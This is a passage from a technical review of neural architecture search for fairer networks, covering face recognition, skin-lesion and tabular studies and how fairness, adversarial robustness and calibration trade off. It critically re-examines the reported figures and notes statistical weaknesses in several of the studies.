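| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.18 + 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.192 | 0.36 + 0.05 × 0.39 = 0.3795 | A |

The preferred design depends on the weights, so SMAC3 changes them each time it samples a new candidate, which directs the search towards different parts of the Pareto front. It also means that no single candidate is the best overall, according to the program's documentation, AutoML's *Multi-Objective Optimization*.

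Taking the largest weighted value lets ParEGO find compromises that a plain weighted sum would miss. Suppose three designs have values of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). Whatever the weights, the third has a weighted sum of 0.6 and one of the other two has a sum of 0.5 or less, so a weighted sum never selects the compromise. With equal weights, ParEGO selects it because it scores 0.33 and the other two score 0.525. The small second term in the formula separates designs that tie on the first term, favouring the one that does better on the other objective.

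ParEGO suits problems in which each trial takes a lot of resources. In *ParEGO*, Knowles compared the method with NSGA-II on test functions, allowing only 100 or 250 trials. ParEGO did better, especially in the worst case. In the face study, each trial meant training a network on eight GPUs, and all the experiments together took 88,493 GPU hours. The amount of computation probably explains why Dooley and colleagues ran only one such search on each dataset.

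### Is the network found on VGGFace2 really better?

The search on VGGFace2 produced one candidate, SMAC_301, and the search on CelebA produced three, SMAC_000, SMAC_010 and SMAC_680. Dooley and colleagues retrained these and the best standard networks with three random seeds. On VGGFace2, the leading networks compare as follows:

| Network | Error | Rank disparity | Errors on women for each error on men |
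|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC_301 | 3.66% | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| DPN | 3.56% or 3.98% | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| ReXNet | 4.09% | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| Swin | 5.47% | 0.38 | 2.5 |

The last column follows from the reported error ratios, assuming that the networks make more errors on women.

The abstract states that the found networks dominate all other high-performing architectures on both datasets. Whether that holds here depends on which of the two errors reported for DPN is correct. In the main comparison, DPN has an error of 3.56%, lower than that of SMAC_301. With that figure, DPN is slightly more accurate and SMAC_301 slightly fairer, so neither dominates. In the appendix, the results for the other four fairness measures give DPN an error of 3.98%, and with that figure SMAC_301 does dominate it. Either way, the two networks' errors differ by less than half a percentage point.

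Dooley and colleagues also compare SMAC_301's error rate with the 4.5% rate of an earlier leading system. DPN, which they trained themselves, is a stronger baseline, so SMAC_301 has much less room to improve on it.

The search reduced errors for both men and women but hardly changed the relative gap between them. If half the test images show women, SMAC_301 has an error of about 5.2% on women and 2.2% on men, compared with 5.8% and 2.3% for ReXNet. SMAC_301 is therefore clearly fairer than ReXNet when judged by rank disparity, but only slightly fairer when judged by the ratio of error rates.

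Dooley and colleagues also ran two other search methods on VGGFace2, NSGA-II and MO-ASHA, an extension of the idea behind Hyperband to several objectives:

| Search method | Error | Rank disparity | Error ratio (0 is equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC3 | 3.66% | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| MO-ASHA | 4.79% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| NSGA-II | 13.19% | 0.60 | 0.49 |

They conclude that the SMAC3 design dominates the others on accuracy and several fairness measures. That is true of rank disparity, but SMAC_301 has the worst error ratio of the three. The comparison also includes only one design from each method, so it is weak evidence of which method would usually do best.

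### Results on CelebA

The improvement on CelebA looks larger. On the test images, the three networks found by the search dominate every standard network whose error is below 10%. One standard configuration, DPN with the MagFace head, is also on the Pareto front, but its error is 13%, compared with 3% to 4% for the found networks.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Dooley and colleagues write that ArcFace has an error of 4.35% on CelebA with their training pipeline and that the best network from their search lowers this to 3.10%, a reduction of about a quarter. Their results table gives errors of 11.30% for ArcFace and 3.22% for the best network found, a reduction of more than two-thirds. The two ArcFace figures may come from different underlying networks, because ArcFace is a head rather than a complete network.

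The designs do little to explain what makes a network fair. Dooley and colleagues observe that the search preferred a 3×3 convolution followed by batch normalisation. But by their numbering, that operation is number 4, which appears in none of the four designs' names. Nine of the 12 slots hold 1×1 convolutions, and SMAC_000 has nothing else in its searched blocks. Either the numbering or the description must be wrong.

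### Combining the search with other methods

Dooley and colleagues compared the search with three established ways of reducing bias in face recognition:

- Flipped assigns random wrong labels to some training images of the group that the network recognises better.
- Angular makes training stricter about separating people in the group that the network recognises less well.
- SensitiveNets adds a second network, trained to remove information about gender from the features.

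On VGGFace2, SMAC_301 without any of these methods had lower error and lower rank disparity than DPN, ReXNet or Swin with any of them. This is the best evidence for the search. On CelebA, the results table includes only one standard network, the ArcFace baseline with 11.30% error, so beating its corrected versions is much weaker evidence.

The comparison may also be unfair to the three competing methods. Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2025) found in *Different Horses for Different Courses* that the results of bias-reduction methods depend on training settings and random seeds, so a test with one setting can favour some methods over others. Dooley and colleagues tuned three settings for their own networks during the search, but they don't describe a similar search for the best settings of the competing methods.

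They also applied the methods to the networks they had found. Each cell gives the error and then the rank disparity:

| Added method | SMAC_301 (VGGFace2) | SMAC_000 (CelebA) | SMAC_010 (CelebA) | SMAC_680 (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66%, 0.23 | 3.25%, 2.18 | 4.14%, 2.27 | 3.22%, 1.96 |
| Flipped | 4.95%, 0.18 | 5.20%, 0.03 | 12.27%, 5.46 | 12.42%, 4.50 |
| Angular | 4.14%, 0.25 | 3.45%, 2.28 | 4.50%, 2.50 | 3.80%, 4.16 |
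| SensitiveNets | 6.20%, 0.41 | 3.45%, 2.18 | 3.99%, 2.12 | 3.29%, 2.09 |

Dooley and colleagues highlight the rank disparity of 0.03, which they call a 98.9% improvement. But error rose from 3.25% to 5.20%, which means 60% more mistakes. The same method made the other two CelebA networks much worse on both measures, although SMAC_010 differs from SMAC_000 only in where one slot applies normalisation.

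A rank disparity near zero can also be an accident. Flipped works by harming recognition of the better-recognised group, which raises that group's average rank. If the average rises far enough to equal the other group's, the disparity is zero. A little more or less harm would give a larger disparity, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Adding an established method to a searched network usually didn't help. Of the 12 combinations in the table, three lowered rank disparity, one left it unchanged and eight raised it. Only SMAC_010 with SensitiveNets lowered both error and disparity.

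### Transfer to other faces, races and ages

A search can fit the peculiarities of one dataset, so it matters whether its networks also work on others. Dooley and colleagues took the trained networks and tested them, without further training, on six other face datasets. These are the accuracies of networks trained on VGGFace2:

| Test dataset | SMAC_301, SGD | DPN, SGD | DPN, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
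| LFW | 96.6% | 93.0% | 78.7% |
| CFP_FF, frontal photographs | 95.1% | 91.8% | 77.2% |
| CFP_FP, frontal and profile | 86.6% | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| AgeDB, different ages | 80.0% | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| CALFW, different ages | 86.1% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| CPLFW, different poses | 81.4% | 73.0% | 60.3% |

SMAC_301 is the most accurate on all six, beating the better DPN by 3 to 8 points. All three networks found on CelebA also beat the standard networks trained on it. The gains in accuracy are therefore not specific to the photographs used in the search. The networks are still well short of the best face recognition systems, which have exceeded 99% on LFW for years.

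To test whether the fairness gains extended to race, Dooley and colleagues used Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a dataset of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. They write that the new networks always outperform existing ones on all five fairness measures, but their summary table shows that the new networks dominate in only five of the ten combinations of training dataset and measure. In the other five, they are only on the Pareto front, which a network can reach just by being the most accurate. The new networks never dominate on the two measures that compare groups by the ratio of their errors or ranks. This fits the VGGFace2 result, in which the ratio between the groups barely improved.

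RFW may make bias look smaller than it is. The dataset includes 6,000 pairs of photographs for each racial group, and Wang and colleagues argue that how its creators selected these pairs hides differences between groups. One network's accuracy on the pairs ranged only from 94.1% to 96.3% across groups. But when Wang and colleagues compared people across the whole dataset, the network rated different people as more similar if they were African or Indian, which makes false matches more likely. Tests based on rank disparity don't use the supplied pairs in the same way, but they don't measure false matches.

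For age, Dooley and colleagues divided AgeDB into four groups, from 1–25 to 76–110, and measured the largest gap in accuracy between any two:

| Network | Training dataset | Accuracy | Largest gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC_301 | VGGFace2 | 80.0% | 18.8 points |
| DPN, SGD | VGGFace2 | 71.9% | 22.5 points |
| DPN, AdamW | VGGFace2 | 61.3% | 21.1 points |
| SMAC_000 | CelebA | 80.2% | 19.6 points |
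| SMAC_010 | CelebA | 80.4% | 26.5 points |
| SMAC_680 | CelebA | 79.9% | 20.1 points |

The searched networks are better than the standard ones, but a gap of 19 points is still very large. SMAC_000 and SMAC_010 have almost equal accuracy and similar rank disparity between men and women, but their age gaps differ by nearly seven points. A network that does well on gender may therefore need separate testing on age.

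### Can a network be fair because it doesn't encode gender?

Dooley and colleagues tried to explain the result with probes, small classifiers that they trained to predict a person's gender from a network's internal features. If a probe succeeds, the features contain information about gender. On held-out images, the probes reached these accuracies:

| Network | Last layer | Second-last layer |
|---|---|---|
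| DPN, three training configurations | 86.0–90.7% | 93.8–95.5% |
| SMAC_301 | 70.0% | 68.2% |

Gender is clearly harder to read from the features of SMAC_301. Dooley and colleagues see this as desirable, because a network trained to recognise individuals shouldn't rely on gender. But SMAC_301's error is still more than twice as high for women as for men, so making gender harder to read doesn't guarantee equal accuracy.

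A network might instead use information about gender to recognise women better. Linghu and colleagues note that demographic information helps recognition and that methods which remove it often lower accuracy. The probes therefore show a difference between the networks, but not why one is fairer. Testing more designs could show whether those that encode less information about gender also have smaller gaps.

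### How much is due to the architecture?

The study's title mentions only fairer architectures, but the search also tuned the head, optimiser and learning rate. In a summary on the AutoML research group's website, Dooley and colleagues attribute the fairer results to architectures and training settings together, which fits their evidence better.

The transfer results show how much training settings can matter. According to the commands in the released code, both DPN networks use the CosFace head and differ only in the optimiser. DPN is 11 to 15 points more accurate with SGD than with AdamW on the six datasets, and on each dataset this gap is larger than SMAC_301's lead over DPN.

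SMAC_301 and the better DPN share a head and optimiser, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the architecture, but their learning rates could still differ. The audit used each network's published default and a fixed rate of 0.1 for SGD, while the search could choose any rate from 0.09 to 0.8. Two of the configurations it found use rates of about 0.28 and 0.32. DPN might also have improved with a rate chosen by search.

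Three further experiments would help to separate the causes:

- training DPN with the settings found for SMAC_301, and SMAC_301 with DPN's settings;
- searching over the training settings alone, with DPN's architecture fixed;
- searching the same space for low error alone.

A comparison with a search for accuracy alone would test whether the fairness objective had any effect. SMAC_301 is accurate, and on VGGFace2 accurate networks already tended to have low rank disparity, so a search for accuracy might have found an equally fair network. Without this comparison, the study shows that searching can improve a network, but not that searching for fairness was necessary.

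Other work does show that a single component can affect demographic groups differently. When Dang and colleagues removed question difficulty from a knowledge-tracing model, the model lost both its extra accuracy and its extra bias. In *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025) added skip connections to a small convolutional network that predicts gender from a photograph, and its accuracy rose for women but fell for men.

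### Searching for fairness in skin images

Dooley and colleagues describe their study as the first to use architecture search for fairness in any application, but FaHaNa came earlier. Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *The Larger The Fairer?*, designed it to find small networks that recognise five skin diseases about equally well on light and dark skin. A reinforcement-learning controller proposes networks and receives the reward

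$$R=\begin{cases}A-U & \text{if the network is fast and accurate enough}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad U=\sum_g|A_g-A|$$

where $A$ is overall accuracy, $A_g$ is accuracy on group $g$ and $U$ is the unfairness score. If overall accuracy is 80%, with 81% on light skin and 60% on dark skin, $U$ is 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21 and the reward is 0.59. The controller can give accuracy and fairness different weights, but Sheng and colleagues weighted them equally.

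FaHaNa keeps the pretrained early layers fixed and searches only the later part of the network, because early layers in MobileNetV2, a compact hand-designed network, responded similarly to light and dark skin, while later ones responded differently. Fixing the early layers reduced the number of possible designs from about 10¹⁹ to 10⁹ and made the search 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast.

These are the main results:

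| Network | Parameters | Light skin | Dark skin | Unfairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.2 million | 81.27% | 58.02% | 0.2325 |
| FaHaNa-Small | 0.4 million | 81.46% | 61.73% | 0.1973 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 83.98% | 65.43% | 0.1855 |
| FaHaNa-Fair | 5.5 million | 84.22% | 66.67% | 0.1755 |

Sheng and colleagues report that FaHaNa-Small is 15.14% fairer than MobileNetV2, but this result is based on very few images. Every dark-skin accuracy in their results is a multiple of 1/81, which suggests that the test set had 81 images of dark skin. If so, FaHaNa-Small classified 50 of them correctly and MobileNetV2 classified 47, while FaHaNa-Fair classified only one more than ResNet-50. With 81 images and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about five percentage points, so neither difference is reliable.

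Another problem is that the light-skin images came from one public collection and the dark-skin images from two others, plus pictures that the team gathered from patients. Some of the gap between groups could therefore reflect differences in cameras, lighting or disease severity between the collections.

More training data reduced unfairness more than the search did. With five times as much dark-skin data, MobileNetV2's unfairness score fell from 0.2325 to 0.1528, well below FaHaNa-Small's original score. FaHaNa-Small also improved, to 0.1365, but its lead over MobileNetV2 shrank by more than half. The reduction in size is much better supported than the gain in fairness, since FaHaNa-Small has about a fifth of MobileNetV2's parameters and runs nearly six times as fast on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer.

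A later method, BiaslessNAS, searches for the data mixture and the architecture together. In *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024), the controller chooses both the network's design and how many images from each group go into a training batch. Searching for both together makes their separate effects harder to identify.

### Fairness searches on tabular data

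Many consequential predictions use tables of facts about people instead of photographs. Some researchers have tried to make these predictions fairer by tuning only the training settings. *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS* (Das and Dooley, 2023) describes a method by Perrone and colleagues that uses Bayesian optimisation to find an accurate model within a limit on bias. It also describes how groups led by Schmucker and by Cruz extended Hyperband to account for fairness.

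Das and Dooley added architecture to the search, which chose the number and width of layers along with the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and dropout (the share of units that training switches off at random). They used two datasets on people's incomes (Adult and ACS-Income) and one on criminal reoffending (COMPAS). Their main measure of fairness was statistical parity difference, the gap between two groups in how often the model makes a favourable prediction.

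They first trained 100 random configurations from each search space with six seeds each. The standard deviation was more than 0.051 for the parity gap and more than 0.023 for accuracy, and some choices changed the gap by as much as 0.40. Because they averaged over seeds, chance in training is unlikely to explain most of this variation, but the variation combines the effects of architecture and training settings.

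Das and Dooley then made the comparison missing from the face study by searching once for accuracy alone and once for accuracy and fairness together. The joint search found much fairer models with little or no loss of accuracy, which suggests that including fairness in the objective can substantially improve fairness.

The two searches also measured accuracy differently, which could explain some of the difference in their results. The search for accuracy alone used ordinary accuracy, while the joint search used balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. If 75% of people in a dataset have low incomes, a model that predicts "low" for everyone has 75% ordinary accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

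The same useless model would have a parity gap of zero because it treats both groups identically. Balanced accuracy keeps the search from choosing it. Das and Dooley found that one family of simple networks often converged to such trivial answers, and they left it out of their main tests.

They report that the joint search also beat a range of established bias-reduction methods. As in the face study, the search tuned its own models while many competing methods ran with default settings, so Ganesh and colleagues' warning applies here too.

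### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the search by Dooley and colleagues. The closest recent study is Jaiswal and colleagues' audit of gender prediction, which covers 266 combinations of ten models, four loss functions and seven test datasets. They found that the architecture, the loss and the dataset all affected both accuracy and the gap between men and women.

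Their results suggest that a search that equalises accuracy between men and women on one dataset could increase the gap on another. The direction of a model's bias changed between three datasets of famous people, each with equal numbers of men and women. A small convolutional network was less accurate on men on two of the datasets, although earlier studies mostly found bias against women. Predicting gender is a different task from identifying a person, so these results are a reason to test the face networks more widely, but they do not show that the networks would fail.

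Current work on fair face recognition tends to change the training instead of searching for an architecture. In 2026, Linghu and colleagues proposed a loss that pushes apart the features of different people from the same demographic group, focusing on the pairs whose features are most similar, since these are most likely to cause false matches. They report smaller demographic gaps than with balanced training data alone, with competitive accuracy. Their review of earlier methods covers loss functions, data balancing and corrections after training, but not architecture search. A developer could combine such a loss with a searched network, although most of the combinations Dooley and colleagues tried didn't help.

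### When a fairer system may still be wrong to use

Dooley and colleagues warn against using their results to justify face recognition. A less biased system could encourage wider deployment, including for surveillance, and a technical improvement doesn't settle whether an organisation should use the technology. They also point out that CelebA, VGGFace2 and the datasets in their transfer tests consist of photographs collected from the web without the subjects' informed consent.

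Das and Dooley see an advantage in letting the user choose the fairness measure. Field experts could work with policy specialists to select a suitable measure and then search for an architecture that does well on it, instead of adopting a method built for another purpose. The choice matters because SMAC_301 looks better than its competitors on rank disparity but not on the ratio of errors between women and men. They add that developers should involve the affected community before using such a system, and that people should have the right to refuse it.

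## Does improving one of these properties help or harm the others?

Across hundreds of image classifiers, most desirable properties tend to improve together. But adversarial training can widen the gaps in accuracy between classes, and training for equal treatment of groups can worsen calibration, so a search that adds one property as an objective can't safely ignore the others. A search can target several properties at once, though each extra objective leaves more designs to choose from and more chances of picking one that scored well by luck.

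### Nine properties of 326 classifiers

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 publicly available networks that classify ImageNet photographs. Besides accuracy and the number of parameters, they measured:

- robustness to attacks (FGSM and ten-step PGD at 8/255), to corruptions, and to unfamiliar kinds of image such as sketches, each as a share of the network's ordinary accuracy;
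- calibration error;
- class balance, which is how evenly accuracy and confidence are spread over the 1,000 classes;
- object focus (relying on the object instead of the background) and shape bias (relying on shape instead of texture).

More accurate networks tended to be more robust to attacks, handle unfamiliar images better and have more similar accuracy across classes. The last link partly follows from the definition, because class accuracies have little room to differ when their average is near 100%. Calibration was the main exception and did not correlate significantly with most of the other properties. The paper reports a significant correlation between calibration and accuracy in one place but omits it from the list of significant correlations in another. Robustness to attacks did not correlate significantly with calibration or with robustness to corruptions.

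Correlations don't show what happens when someone changes a network, so Hesse and colleagues also compared matched groups of models. These are five of their ten comparisons:

| Change | Accuracy | Share kept under attack | Share kept on corrupted images | Calibration error | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More training data (transformers) | 81% → 84% | 21% → 17% | 69% → 75% | 0.0046 → 0.0027 | 0.79 → 0.80 |
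| Pretraining without labels, then fine-tuning | 81% → 84% | 16% → 24% | 67% → 73% | 0.0034 → 0.0045 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Adversarial training | 82% → 74% | 12% → 52% | 66% → 62% | 0.0056 → 0.0068 | 0.80 → 0.78 |
| Transformers instead of convolutions | 81% → 81% | 11% → 20% | 62% → 69% | 0.0048 → 0.0046 | 0.79 → 0.80 |
| B-cos layers, meant to be easier to interpret | 77% → 75% | 7% → 2% | 58% → 26% | 0.0033 → 0.0115 | 0.77 → 0.75 |

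(The calibration figures combine ECE with a second error averaged over all 1,000 classes, so they are much smaller than ordinary ECEs.)

The two architecture changes moved the properties together, with transformers improving them and B-cos layers worsening them. Changes in training and data more often improved one property at the expense of another. However, Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of transformers with convolutional networks is the least controlled of the ten, and several of its differences aren't statistically significant. None of the ten comparisons separates searched networks from hand-designed ones.

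The choice of measure affects some of these results. One long training recipe seemed to raise the share of accuracy that networks kept under attack from 12% to 47%, but under AutoAttack the share rose only from 3% to 5%. The same networks kept 6% of their accuracy on corrupted images, a surprisingly low figure that needs checking.

Similarly, the high class balance of vision-language models, which match images to written class names, may be a poor measure of how evenly they perform. Their class balance rose from 0.79 to 0.90, while their calibration error rose nearly eightfold, to 0.0337. Both increases could have occurred because the models give every class almost the same tiny probability. Their average confidence would then hardly differ between classes, which raises class balance, but would be far below their accuracy, which raises calibration error. A network with 74% accuracy that gave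 each class a probability of about 0.1% would have a calibration error of about 0.037, close to the reported figure.

The correlations also differ between kinds of network. Transformers that were more robust to attacks also tended to be more robust to corruptions. The correlation was negative only among convolutional networks trained on the smaller version of ImageNet. A search within one space of architectures therefore can't rely on correlations measured across all 326 models.

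### Adversarial training and gaps between classes

In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class, yet the errors became much more uneven:

| Class | Error, standard training | Error, adversarial training | Error under PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
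| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

With standard training, the network misclassified every image of these four classes under PGD attack. Adversarial training reduced the error under attack by 66 points for cars but only 17 points for cats. On ordinary images, it multiplied the errors for both cats and cars by about three. The gap between them therefore tripled, from 9.5 to 28.7 points, while their ratio fell slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7. The ratio of cat error to ship error rose from 3.2 to 5.4.

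Xu and colleagues used a simple model with two classes to argue that the wider gaps aren't just a consequence of lower average accuracy. Suppose each image is a single number. The easy class is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class is centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The best dividing line is at −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one.

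An attacker who can move every number by 1 in effect brings the centres to −1 and 1. The best line against this attack is at 0.24, closer to the hard class. With this line, the errors on unaltered data are 1.3% for the easy class and 18.9% for the hard class. The average error rises from 8.5% to 10.1%, but the gap between the classes more than doubles. In the real network, errors rose for the easy classes too, so a shift of this kind can explain only part of the result.

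The effect appears in more than one network. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes across datasets, architectures and optimisers, and adversarial training seemed to widen them. Giving more weight to the weaker classes lowered overall accuracy or robustness. The effect was smaller in Hesse and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, where class balance fell from 0.80 to 0.78.

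A recent follow-up shows how much the conclusion depends on the measure. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, examined 17 adversarially robust CIFAR-10 networks, using a score based on how large a change each image is guaranteed to withstand. Cats were the weakest class in 13 networks and dogs in the other four. The paper concludes that more robust networks tend to have greater disparity between classes. Averages calculated from its full results give a more mixed picture:

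| Networks | Gap between best and worst class | Score of worst class | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the highest overall scores | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Five with the lowest overall scores | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The high-scoring networks have a larger absolute gap between classes, but their weakest class is much more robust and their robustness is more even across classes in relative terms. The score also depends on confidence, so a network that resists attacks well can score low because its confidence is low. Newer work on training methods often uses relative measures. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), for example, reports the worst class's accuracy and the standard deviation across classes divided by the average.

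### From classes to groups of people

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested how adversarial training affects gaps between groups of people, which results on gaps between cats and cars don't show. They used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Adversarial training hardly changed the gap between the sexes on unaltered data. A small neural network predicted a high income more often for men than for women, by 18.6 percentage points with standard training and 18.3 with adversarial training.

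They then added a limit on this difference, called the parity gap, to the adversarial training. Under attack, the network had these results:

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap | Gap in high earners recognised (men minus women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.8% | 24.2 points | 6.4 points |
| Adversarial | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Adversarial, with parity limit | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |

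The limit halved the parity gap and lowered accuracy by three points. However, the last column, which counts only people who really have high incomes, changed sign and stayed about the same size. The network had recognised high-earning men more reliably than high-earning women, and with the limit the reverse was true. In a search that optimised only the parity gap, this would count as a clear success. The results are averages over only three runs on simple models, and the last column varied by about five points between runs.

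Fairness methods can also reduce robustness. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites evidence that these methods can move training examples closer to the boundary between classes, where a smaller change to the input can fool the model. Giving an underrepresented group more influence during training can make the model easier to attack on examples from that group.

### What happens to calibration

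Adversarial training usually makes a network less confident, which improves calibration only if the network was overconfident to begin with. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with normally trained counterparts. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident, but they weren't always better calibrated on ordinary images.

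On CIFAR-10, the paper reports an average ECE of 0.19 for the robust networks and 0.67 for the others. The 0.67 can't be an ordinary ECE, because a network that is right 95% of the time and overconfident throughout has an ECE of at most 0.05. The robust networks may still be better calibrated, but many of them had extra training data that their counterparts lacked.

Hesse and colleagues found the opposite tendency in 11 pairs of ImageNet models, where calibration error rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068 with adversarial training. This evidence is weak because their test used a threshold of p < 0.2. When they restricted the comparison to three older ResNets like those of Grabinski and colleagues, adversarial training reduced average ECE from 0.27 to 0.09, so the effect evidently depends on the models. One reason may be that newer networks tend to be underconfident, as Hekler and colleagues found,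 and lowering their confidence further would make calibration worse.

Adversarial training may help calibration more when images are degraded. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that it substantially improved calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, even after temperature scaling. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) try to correct both overconfidence and underconfidence by combining adversarial training with training on images altered to expose underconfidence.

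Fairness and calibration can conflict more sharply. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) tested two fairness methods on a model that detects abusive text. The first gave some training examples more weight. It tripled overall ECE and about tripled the calibration gaps for comments about Black and white people. The second trained for the worst-performing group. It removed the measurable gaps between groups, but only by making confidence unreliable for everyone, with an overall ECE ten times as high as with ordinary training.

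### MoENAS: a search with four objectives

MoENAS, the method of Mecharbat and colleagues, searches for small networks that detect whether an image contains a person. It starts from MobileViTv2, a small vision transformer in which each of nine layers normally processes every part of the image with a single block of weights. MoENAS gives each of these layers between one and eight such blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each part of the image to one of them. A design is therefore a list of nine numbers, and there are 8⁹, or about 134 million, possible designs. Extra experts make the network larger but hardly increase the computation per image, since only one expert processes each part.

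The search has four objectives: accuracy on the test images, similar accuracy across ten skin tones, accuracy in poor light, and a small difference between validation and test accuracy. It only considers networks with one to three million parameters. Mecharbat and colleagues trained 127 designs, which took about 299 GPU hours, and used the results to fit XGBoost models. These combine many small decision trees to predict each objective from the nine numbers, so the search can score new designs without training them.

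The paper reports 4.02% higher accuracy, 3.80% higher robustness and a skin-tone gap of 5.60% instead of the 14.09% average in the earlier audit. "Robustness" here means accuracy in poor light, and the experiments include no adversarial attacks. The headline figures also seem to combine two different networks:

| Network | Test accuracy | Lightest skin | Darkest skin | Poor light | Implied validation accuracy |
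|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViTv2 (starting point) | 87.0% | 93.2% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 87.7% | 95.2% | 84.2% | 83.5% | 92.3% |
| MoENAS-S | 90.3% | 95.6% | 90.6% | 84.5% | 90.5% |
| MoENAS-XXS | 91.7% | 96.6% | 88.3% | 90.3% (87.3% in the text) | 95.5% |

The gains of 4.02 and 3.80 points match the difference between MoENAS-XXS and MobileNetV2, but the 5.60% gap is for MoENAS-S. The skin-tone figures are also inconsistent. In the paper's detailed results, the skin-tone gap averages 9.7 points for the existing networks and is 5.0 points for MoENAS-S, so the search roughly halved it.

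A more serious problem is that the test images seem to have guided the search. The test set is FACET, and three of the four search objectives use FACET alone. The fourth compares it with validation images from COCO. Mecharbat and colleagues don't describe setting aside part of FACET for the final evaluation, so the chosen designs' scores may partly reflect luck on those images.

The possible size of this effect can be estimated from the number of images. Nearly all the dark-skin accuracies in the paper are multiples of 1/682, which suggests a group of 682 images. At an accuracy near 87%, the standard error is then about 1.3 points. If 127 networks were equally good and their errors independent, the one that scored highest would appear about 3.4 points better than it was. Real networks tend to fail on the same images, so the bias is probably smaller. It could explain part, but probably not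 all, of MoENAS-S's 5.6-point lead over its starting point on dark skin.

Another explanation is that MoENAS-S may simply predict "person" more often than its starting point, which would raise its accuracy on FACET for every skin tone, as in the audit of existing networks. The implied validation accuracies suggest this, because MoENAS-S is three points less accurate than its starting point on COCO, which contains images with and without people. Predicting "person" more often would also shrink the difference between validation and test accuracy, which the search uses to measure generalisation. Reporting false alarms on images without people would show whether this happened. The improvement in accuracy is more convincing for MoENAS-XXS, which does better than its starting point on both datasets.

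### Why each added objective makes the search harder

Adding an objective gives a design another way to avoid being dominated. Suppose a search has found five designs:

| Design | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap between groups | On the front with two objectives? | With all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 9 points | yes | yes |
| B | 94% | 45% | 8 points | yes | yes |
| C | 93% | 42% | 4 points | no | yes |
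| D | 92% | 44% | 6 points | no | yes |
| E | 91% | 41% | 7 points | no | no |

B dominates C, D and E on the two accuracies. When the gap between groups is added as a third objective, C and D join the Pareto front because their gaps are smaller than B's. Only E stays off the front, because C is better on all three objectives.

The front grows quickly in larger searches. If $n$ designs have unrelated scores on $k$ objectives, the expected number on the front is

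$$E_k(n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{E_{k-1}(i)}{i},\qquad E_1(n)=1$$

If the designs are ranked on one objective, the design in place $i$ is on the front only if none of those above it dominates it on the remaining objectives, which has probability $E_{k-1}(i)/i$. With 1,000 designs, the front has on average 7 or 8 members for two objectives, 29 for three, 76 for four and 157 for five. The front is smaller when objectives improve together and larger when they conflict. The correlations that Hesse and colleagues measured matter to a search because an objective that closely follows accuracy adds few designs to the front.

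Measurement error can also put a design on the Pareto front, because a single score that is good by chance is enough. Adding objectives makes this more likely. The designs with the best score on any one objective are the most likely to be there by chance, so they need retraining and testing on new images.

Some objectives take more computation to evaluate than others. ECE needs only the predictions already made to measure accuracy, and group gaps also need group labels. Corruption tests and adversarial training take far more computation. MoENAS could use four objectives partly because all of them come from ordinary predictions on two sets of images.

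Few methods combine many goals. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey by Dong, Wang and colleagues, notes that having several objectives and computationally demanding evaluations limits how much a search can explore. Gambella and colleagues observe in HERCULES that methods have often treated even efficiency and robustness separately. Of the 15 earlier surveys they list, only two cover robustness thoroughly. One of those two also covers efficiency, but none of the 15 covers robustness, efficiency and continual learning (adapting to new tasks without forgetting old ones) together. Their list of metrics from the methods they review includes no measure of calibration or fairness between groups.

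Someone still has to choose one network from the front. Hesse and colleagues offer a weighted score based on how many standard deviations a network is above average on each property. None of their top five networks was adversarially trained when the attacks were FGSM and PGD, but all five were when the attack was AutoAttack. Most networks keep almost no accuracy under AutoAttack, so the few that resist it are more than 20 standard deviations above average on robustness to attacks. Although this property has only a small weight, it contributes about 1.2 of the winner's 1.45 points. A user could reduce the weight, but would first have to decide how much robustness is worth compared with the other properties.
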